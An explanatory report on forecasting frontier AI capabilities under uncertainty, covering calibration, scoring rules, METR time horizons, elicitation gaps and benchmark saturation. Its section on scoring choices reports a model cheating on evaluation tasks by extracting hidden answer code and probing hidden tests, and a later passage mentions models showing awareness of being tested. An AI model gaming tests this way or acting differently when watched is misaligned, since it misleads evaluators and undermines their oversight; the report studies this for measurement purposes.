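# How forecasters should treat acknowledged uncertainty about the capability limits of frontier AI systems

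## What is forecast, and what can be unknown about it

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and software it runs in. Companies, governments and research groups forecast, for example, how well such systems will write software next year, or when one will carry out a scientific project from start to finish. These forecasts start from measurements of today's systems, and the people who build and test the systems admit that the measurements are incomplete. They do not know everything a system can do or where progress will stop.

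Suppose a forecaster is predicting the length of task that the best AI system will complete half the time at the end of next year, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Her best guess is one month of full-time work, and she gives an 80% chance that the answer lies between two weeks and two months. Then a developer tells her, "We do not know what this system can do." She can widen the forecast, keeping one month in the middle but stretching the range to between one week and four months. She can move it, making the middle two months and the range one to four months. Or she can leave it alone, because she already knew that developers were unsure when she chose her range.

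The widened forecast and the moved one both give a 10% chance of more than four months, so a planner who worries only about very capable systems may not notice which of the two she is using. They differ at the lower end, where the original forecast gave a 10% chance of less than two weeks. That chance is about 26% in the widened forecast and about half a percent in the moved one, assuming a bell curve over doublings of task length. A planner deciding whether to spend money now or wait could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the two forecasts.

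### Three things a developer may not know

The developer's sentence is also ambiguous because it may be about the system that exists now. Suppose a test team asks a model to find a flaw in a piece of software, and it fails. A month later, another team gives the same model better tools and a hundred attempts instead of one, and it finds the flaw. The second team used better elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A system's capability limit is the hardest thing it can do, and a failed test does not establish where that limit lies.

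The sentence may instead be about how far current methods can go, such as whether a language model built the way today's are, however large, could ever carry a year-long research project to a new result. This limit applies to a whole line of systems, most of which nobody has built, so a developer could know everything about today's model and still not know the answer.

Forecasters may instead be uncertain about dates. A forecaster can be certain that some AI system will one day complete a month-long programming project and have no idea whether that will happen in 2027 or 2035. She also has to specify which event she is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the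 transformation of society. Ordinary firms may not buy a system for month-long projects until years after a laboratory demonstrates one.

Evidence about one of these unknowns does not settle the others. Better elicitation may show that today's system is more capable than anyone thought, which might bring some forecast dates forward, but it would not rule out a ceiling on what current methods can achieve. A forecaster who thinks there may be such a ceiling should reserve some probability for current methods never reaching the capability in question, rather than spread all of it over the coming years.

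### Forecast distributions, calibration and sharpness

A forecast distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values of an outcome, rather than a single best guess. Its median is the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Its 80% interval usually leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the interval and a 10% chance that it falls above. The forecaster with the month-long task had a median of one month and an 80% interval of two weeks to two months.

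One outcome is weak evidence of whether a distribution was good, since even an excellent forecaster should see one outcome in five land outside her 80% intervals. Judging forecasters therefore requires a record of their forecasts and the outcomes. In an invented example, four forecasters each give an 80% interval for the same ten future test scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Forecaster | Width of each interval | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above |
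|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 points | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 20 points | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 60 points | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A is calibrated on this record because her 80% intervals contained eight of ten outcomes. B and C each caught only four, but their misses differed. B missed on both sides, so her intervals were too narrow. The outcomes C missed all fell above her intervals, which suggests that the widths were sensible but the centres were too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, C could reach eight hits by widening each interval to about 37 points, though her remaining misses would still all be above the intervals. She could also reach eight by raising each centre about 12 points and keeping the original width.

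With longer records, statisticians make this diagnosis from a histogram. For each outcome, they calculate the share of the forecast distribution that lay below it, then plot these shares. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read the plot: a calibrated record gives a flat histogram, distributions that are too narrow often give a U shape, distributions that are too wide give a hump, and biased ones give a triangle. Ten forecasts are too few for a firm diagnosis. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would catch six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. But AI test scores tend to rise together, so six misses on the high side may all reflect the same surprise.

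D never missed, but her forecasts are nearly useless because they lack sharpness, which is how narrow a forecast distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration depends on both the forecast and the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose aiming for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

D's intervals were too wide for the probability she attached to them, but a forecaster's intervals can be too wide even when her calibration looks fine. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues compared a forecaster who knows the current state of the weather with one who ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every round. Their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, so both forecasters look calibrated by that measure. But the second forecaster's intervals were about 40% wider, with an average width of 4.65 compared with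 3.29. A forecaster who hears that the limits of AI are unknown, and responds by discarding what she does know about recent progress, may likewise be calibrated over the long run but give wider intervals than necessary.

### Scoring rules

To rank forecasters, researchers need one number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule provides it by assigning a score to each pair of forecast and outcome. Some plausible rules fail because they reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, and the rule gives her a score equal to the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. If she states 70%, she expects 0.58 points (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but if she states 100%, she expects 0.70.

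Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating what she believes. The Brier score is strictly proper. In its common form for yes-or-no events, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. Her expected penalty rises to 0.25 if she overclaims by stating 90% or states 50% to look modest, and to 0.30 if she states 100%.

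The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is minus infinity if she gave that outcome no chance. A forecaster who gives zero probability to "AI systems will do this by 2030" therefore risks a score that no later success can make up for.

Forecasts of quantities such as dates and task lengths need a scoring rule that covers the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier penalty at every possible threshold and adds up the results. The score is in the same units as the quantity forecast, such as hours or years, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error. The two weather forecasters scored 0.56 and 0.78, where lower is better, so the score shows the waste that their hit rates did not.

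Long scored records also make it possible to identify people who forecast unusually well. A superforecaster is a person selected for a record of accurate forecasts on resolved questions. Those questions need not have been about AI, and whether skill at forecasting elections or oil prices carries over to AI is an empirical question.

### Uncertainty that evidence can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

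Two forecasters may both say 50% for different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing a coin flip with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while no available information will tell them how the coin will land. Statisticians call uncertainty about the coin aleatoric (due to chance variation) and uncertainty about the word epistemic (due to lack of knowledge).

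The difference may not matter to a forecaster who must give one number today. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way, treating 50% the same whatever the source of the uncertainty. The difference starts to matter once the forecaster can postpone the decision or pay to find out more. Waiting a month for a better test makes sense if the doubt is about what a present system can do, but not if it is about the coin.

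The distinction between the two kinds is less firm than the coin example suggests. A die roll follows from the physics of the throw, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that it counts as chance only relative to a model that does not track the details. Similarly, whether a laboratory finds a better training method next year is close to a coin flip for an outsider, but much less so for the researcher who has seen the early results.

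More evidence helps only if it is the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction that has a hidden switch and two places to make observations. In the first place, every observation is a fair coin flip, regardless of the switch. In the second, the observation shows the switch's position. A forecaster who has to predict what happens in the second place but collects data only in the first knows no more after a million observations than she did at the start. A single observation in the second place would give her the answer. In a noisier version, a small share of the data does come from the second place, and the amount of data she needs grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one observation in a thousand is useful, she learns next to nothing from a few dozen. The analogy with AI testing is loose, but running the same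 short, easy tests ten thousand more times likewise gives a very exact score on short, easy tests, and may provide no information about what the system would do with better tools or on a task that takes a person a month.

All of this assumes that the forecaster has a distribution, but sometimes people disagree about which one to use. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. A roulette player faces chance but not deep uncertainty, because everyone accepts the same model of the wheel.

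Uncertainty about how far current AI methods can go looks much more like deep uncertainty than like the known odds of roulette. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. More data of the same sort will probably not resolve their disagreement soon, since they differ over what the data imply. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level combines uncertainty about today's systems, disagreement over how far the methods can go, and ordinary luck, such as a failed training run or a disruption in the supply of chips.

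### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Most forecasts of AI capability predict a measurement, most commonly a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Because the tasks stay the same, a forecaster can compare systems released years apart. But Sarma and colleagues list three ways a benchmark becomes less informative over time: test questions leak into the training data (contamination), developers tune their systems towards the test, and the best systems come so close to full marks that the score can no longer rise (saturation). They report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. After that, scores can stay flat at 98% because the test has reached its limit, even if the systems are still improving.

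A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Unlike a test with a fixed top mark, this scale has no natural maximum. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes such estimates. An evaluator times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

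A 50% horizon of 20 hours means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 20 hours, though it may well finish them much faster. This does not mean that the system can replace a person for half a week, because it fails the other half of those tasks, and the tasks in the set may not resemble the person's job. The same system's 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

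Forecasters usually describe growth in the horizon by its doubling time. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). For example, a 20-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 160 hours after a year, or one month of full-time work. With a doubling time of six months it reaches 80 hours, and with three months it reaches 320. These are the figures of the forecaster with the month-long task. Her range of two weeks to two months means she is unsure whether the doubling time is closer to six months or three.

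The formula lets the horizon double forever, so the forecaster has to account for a possible capability limit separately. She also depends on evaluators being able to check the result. To measure a one-month horizon, they need tasks that take skilled people about a month.

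## Why the limits of current AI systems are not known

When an AI system completes a task that takes a skilled person a week, the tester knows it can do that task, but a system that fails might have succeeded with different tools or instructions, or more time. A test result is therefore usually a minimum estimate of what the system can do. But a result can also be too high, for instance when the test tasks are tidier than the work the forecaster cares about.

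### Better tools raise the score

Evaluators test a model using software they call a harness or scaffold. The harness passes the task to the model, runs any tools the model calls, and controls what information carries over from one step to the next.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, was 99.9%. Those features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests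 and condense long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A forecaster who saw only the Standard scores would have thought Astra was far from mastering these games, when it mostly lacked a way to retain its earlier thinking. Raising the reasoning effort would not have corrected that impression, because Astra scored 34 points lower at maximum effort in the Standard harness than with no reasoning effort in the other harness. In the Standard harness, it also scored lower at low effort than at none, so testers cannot assume that a higher effort setting improves performance.

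The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a system performs in a test and how well it could perform. Testers can measure only the part of the gap that they have already closed. A team that had stopped at 62.7% would not have known that another 37 points were available, and a score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure any further gap.

Differences in elicitation can also distort the trend across models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retained reasoning and condensed histories on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had passed the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the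 model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

If tests understated every model's time horizon by the same factor, a forecaster would underestimate the levels but still get the doubling time right. If elicitation improves between tests, however, she gets the doubling time wrong, because she credits the new model with gains that the old one could also have made with better elicitation.

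Evaluators also have limited time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix failures that do not reflect the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A company or a criminal group that spends months adapting the same model to one kind of work may well get it to do more than the evaluators did.

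### Tests run out of hard tasks

Even perfect elicitation would not show the limit of a system that has saturated the test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on such a test.

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It has no maximum, but evaluators can estimate it well only if they have tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including some that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

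Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded the range the suite could measure. In May 2026 METR estimated its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, so solving one more of them raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom. That is about 2.7 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR warned alongside the estimate that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

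A forecaster should treat "at least 16 hours" as a lower bound, because the test cannot measure higher values. If she plots the result as exactly 16 hours, and does the same for the next model, her chart will show progress levelling off even if capabilities are still improving.

The lengths of the long tasks are themselves uncertain. When METR (2026) announced this version of the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In November ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, worked out how much errors in the human times could matter:

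- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.
- Taking account of the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

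A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than the current level. But the doubling time could also change if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption held fairly well, which is reassuring for forecasts that start from today's horizons of many hours. It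 is unknown whether the assumption also holds for tasks that take several weeks.

METR has since extended its measurements. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the longer tasks have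 let METR measure systems that the old suite could not, at least until a model passes most of the new tasks as well.

Each extension costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong essay, reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. Timing a skilled person on a month-long task requires paying for a month of work.

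### Scoring choices change the result

Two evaluators can report very different time horizons from the same test runs. An evaluation published in June (METR, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

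METR normally counts these attempts as failures, and doing so gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded them, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

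Changing how cheating is marked raises the figure from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of AI progress.

The right way to score cheating attempts depends partly on the forecast. Someone predicting how much ordinary programming Sol can take over should not count stolen answers as finished work. But marking every cheating attempt as a failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had been closed. Sol's skill at finding the shortcut is relevant to someone predicting break-ins, though it does not show that Sol could do 270 hours of software engineering.

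METR still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but a forecaster should not use the conclusion as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

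### When a score is too high

Contamination raises test scores. Suppose a model can solve 60 of the 100 questions in a test, and 20 questions picked at random have leaked into its training data along with their answers. It would have solved about 12 of those 20 anyway, so it gains about 8 marks and scores about 68. A forecaster who took 68 as a lower bound on the model's ability would be wrong. Faulty questions can lower scores, because a model that answers correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong.

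A larger problem is that test tasks differ from ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and it scores them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR lists, such as that the tasks rarely punish mistakes and don't involve dealing with other people or AI systems. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. But the levels differed a great deal between fields, and METR also found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

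The November tests included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

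In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI released about AI use inside the companies to estimate the length of tasks their systems complete 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

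Part of that difference comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. If the full factor of ten applied, benchmarks would still overstate the horizon three- or fourfold. The comparison is rough, because Naam infers the benchmark horizons from a capability index, and company staff may give their AI systems harder tasks than benchmark tasks of the same length. Still, a 16-hour horizon is closer to a floor on what a system can do in self-contained software tasks with a checkable answer, and it would be a mistake to read it as a floor for an ordinary job.

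### What "cannot rule out" means for a forecaster

Developers often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. This is a weaker claim than saying they have evidence that it has, and how much weaker depends on how thoroughly they tested the model.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into a well-defended network without help. A test team has the model try, and it fails. If a capable model would pass this test 95% of the time and an incapable one never would, her probability should fall to about 2%. If a capable model would pass only half the time, because the team had a poor harness and only two days, her probability should fall to about 18%. If nobody ran a test, her probability should stay at 30%.

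A developer that rules something out only when its probability is below 5% would say "cannot rule out" in the second and third cases, and also if the model had nearly passed and the probability was 80%. From the phrase alone, the forecaster can infer only that the probability is above the developer's cut-off, which the developer may never have stated. To narrow her estimate, she needs to know which tests the developer ran and how likely a capable model would have been to fail them. Outsiders may be unable to find this out. For example, Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

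Developers will also have to use the phrase more often as their tests run out of hard tasks. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability. A perfect score cannot put an upper limit on what Astra can do. The ExploitGym score is below the maximum, but better elicitation might raise it.

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities can resolve within weeks, as it did for the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level for cybersecurity in the framework the company uses to classify dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached that level. Anyone who had treated the August statement as a formality would have been wrong. However, the two statements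 alone do not show how much of the change in OpenAI's assessment came from further testing and how much from further work on the model.

Other cases were never resolved so clearly. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra precautions because it could not rule out that they would help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Transformer, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed the risk. OpenAI later determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High level for biological and chemical capabilities, but that model is much newer, so the finding does not settle what GPT-5 could do. Choosing safeguards as if a model had reached a capability level does not make it more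 likely that the model has that capability.

A "cannot rule out" statement would clearly prove unfounded only if the model failed a test that a model with the suspected capability would almost certainly pass. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest, because one way of scoring it left open a time horizon of more than 270 hours, while METR's other evidence pointed to a much less exceptional model. Developers have little reason to run a demanding test on a model they have already replaced. But they do announce when a model reaches a capability level, so a forecaster who collects only announcements will overestimate how often "cannot rule out" turns into "reached".

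## How uncertainty about limits changes a probability distribution

Forecasters who disagree about AI progress often use different models, or rules for turning past results into a prediction. One model extends the trend of the past two years, and another the slower trend since 2019. A forecaster who does not know which to trust can take a weighted average of their distributions. If the models' predictions differ, the average is wider than the typical individual distribution, and a short formula gives the difference.

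### Averaging over forecasting models

Suppose one forecasting model predicts that the time horizon will double four times over the next year, and another predicts that it will double twice. Each prediction has a standard deviation of one doubling. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a bell curve about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A forecaster who trusts the two models equally has an average prediction of three doublings.

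The law of total variance says that the variance of her combined forecast is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *M*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *M*])

Here *Y* is the number of doublings and *M* is the forecasting model. The outer E and Var are taken over the models, weighted by how much she trusts each. The variance within each model is 1, so the first term is 1. The models predict two and four doublings, and she weights them equally, so the second term is also 1. The total variance is 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41 doublings. Her forecast is therefore 41% wider than either model's own because the models disagree. If she gave the slower model 90% of the weight, the second term would fall to 0.36 and the standard deviation to 1.17.

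Now a developer tells her that nobody knows how fast AI will improve. She included two models because she already knew that, so she should not change her forecast. Adding the second term again would count the same disagreement twice and raise her standard deviation to 1.73.

She should change the forecast if the developer has pointed to a possibility that neither model includes, such as progress stopping altogether. She can add a third model that predicts no further doublings. If she gives it a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the standard deviation rises to about 1.6 and the average prediction falls from 3 doublings to 2.7.

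The variance does not describe the whole distribution. If each of the two original models had a standard deviation of half a doubling, the combined forecast would have peaks near two and four doublings. The average would be three doublings, even though both models give that outcome a low probability. To find the chance of passing a particular level, she should average the probabilities the models give for that level instead of drawing one bell curve around the mean.

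In March, METR (2026) analyzed how its statistical choices affect time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable ways of fitting the success curve gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The interval from METR's standard method was much wider, at 5 to 66 hours (reported by Lee). Because variances add, the choice of curve contributes little to the total uncertainty. Even if half the methods gave the highest figure and half the lowest, including their disagreement would widen the interval by only about 5%, measured in doublings. However, most of the alternatives gave a lower horizon than the standard method, so a forecaster who takes them seriously should also lower her estimate.

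### How long until a one-month task?

The kind of ignorance that matters most depends on the forecast. If a model's time horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) days. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings above 16 hours.

In its January announcement, METR gave three doubling times for the horizon, depending on which models it included in the trend: 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a one-month task and a 2,000-hour task, which is about a year of work, at each rate. It also shows how those times change if the doubling time stays at 131 days but the starting point varies across METR's interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5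 to 55 hours.

| Assumption | Days to 167 hours | Days to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 16 hours, doubling every 89 days | 300 | 617 |
| Start at 16 hours, doubling every 131 days | 443 | 911 |
| Start at 16 hours, doubling every 196 days | 665 | 1,369 |
| Start at 55 hours, doubling every 131 days | 210 | 678 |
| Start at 8.5 hours, doubling every 131 days | 562 | 1,030 |
| **Spread from the growth rate** | **365** | **752** |
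| **Spread from the starting point** | **352** | **352** |

The three growth rates put the one-month task between March 2027 and March 2028, counting from 8 May 2026, when METR published the Mythos Preview estimate.

An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, so the resulting spread in dates is 352 days for both targets. An error in the doubling time is repeated with each doubling, so the spread it causes grows with distance. The two spreads are about equal for a one-month task. For a task of one working week, varying the doubling time gives 117 to 260 days, while varying the starting point gives anything from "already reached" to 292 days. Better tests of today's systems would therefore help a lot with forecasts for the next few months, where uncertainty about present ability matters most. Uncertainty about the trend matters most for distant forecasts, and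 someone forecasting year-long tasks would still face a range of about two years even if she knew today's horizon exactly.

The law of total variance also shows how much a forecast should widen when a forecaster learns that the starting point is uncertain. If she takes 16 hours as exact and gives the three growth rates equal weight, her standard deviation for the horizon one year ahead is 0.92 doublings. If she also includes METR's range for Mythos Preview, read as a 95% interval, the standard deviation rises by 25%, to 1.15. The same change widens a two-year forecast by only 7% but makes a three-month forecast about three times as wide. This calculation treats errors in the starting point and the trend as independent, but in practice they are linked, because overestimating the newest model's horizon also makes the trend look steeper.

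### How far to trust the calculation

The three growth rates come from largely the same measurements, so they are not independent evidence. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days per doubling, which puts the one-month task 362 to 545 days away. That range is half as wide as the one in the table. A forecaster who relied on METR's interval alone would miss the uncertainty about which years to include in the trend.

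The choice of test tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of the models were the same, but the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Starting from 16 hours, the shorter doubling time alone would bring the year-long task forward by about 240 days. In another January post on METR's site (METR, 2026), a main contributor to its time-horizon paper warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

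The doubling times in the table also predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about 42 days at the middle rate. It hardly changed the trend since 2023, for which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a revised doubling time of about 129 days (interval 104 to 158). METR measured Mythos Preview after the fix, so its 16-hour figure needs no adjustment.

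The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so the true waiting times may be shorter. They could also be longer because of errors in the human times. METR probably overestimated the times for many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, and it calculates that correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. It stresses that this adjustment is very uncertain.

For everyday research work, the starting point may be much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If the horizon was three hours in October and doubles every 131 days, it would reach one month 758 days later. However, the agents were improving quickly. They succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks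 in the two months were comparable, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

The largest assumption is that the growth rate stays constant. METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. METR considered a curve that levels off, but it had seen no sign of slowing, and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists far above today's systems.

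Growth may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would become 69, and the one-month task would be 233 days away instead of 443. This is a rough illustration, because the index measures something different from the time horizon and covers only one company. Still, 233 days is shorter than the wait from a 16-hour start at any of the table's three growth rates.

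### Widening changes the chance of reaching a level

Widening a distribution raises the probability assigned to some events and lowers it for others, even when the median stays the same. Yet some forecasters widen a distribution because it seems modest.

When the forecaster with the one-month median widens her 80% interval to between one week and four months, her standard deviation rises from 0.78 to 1.56 doublings.

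| Task length | Position in the original forecast | Chance of exceeding it, original | Chance of exceeding it, widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 months | One standard deviation below the median | 84% | 69% |
| 1 month | Median | 50% | 50% |
| 1.7 months | One above | 16% | 31% |
| 3 months | Two above | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 5 months | Three above | 0.1% | 6.7% |

The chance of exceeding three months is seven times higher in the widened forecast. A government preparing for very capable systems might start spending because of that change. A company that plans to hand over projects of just over half a month to AI would become less confident, because its chance of having a good enough system has dropped from 84% to 69%.

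The average task length also rises, from about 1.16 months to 1.80 months, although the median is still one month. Each doubling adds more hours than the one before, so the long upper tail pulls up the average. A planner whose costs depend on the average would see a 55% increase.

These changes are justified if the forecaster has found uncertainty that she had left out. But she cannot work out from "we do not know the limits" whether to double the spread or increase it by a quarter, and the chance of exceeding three months depends heavily on that choice. If the spread were 25% wider, that chance would be 5.5%.

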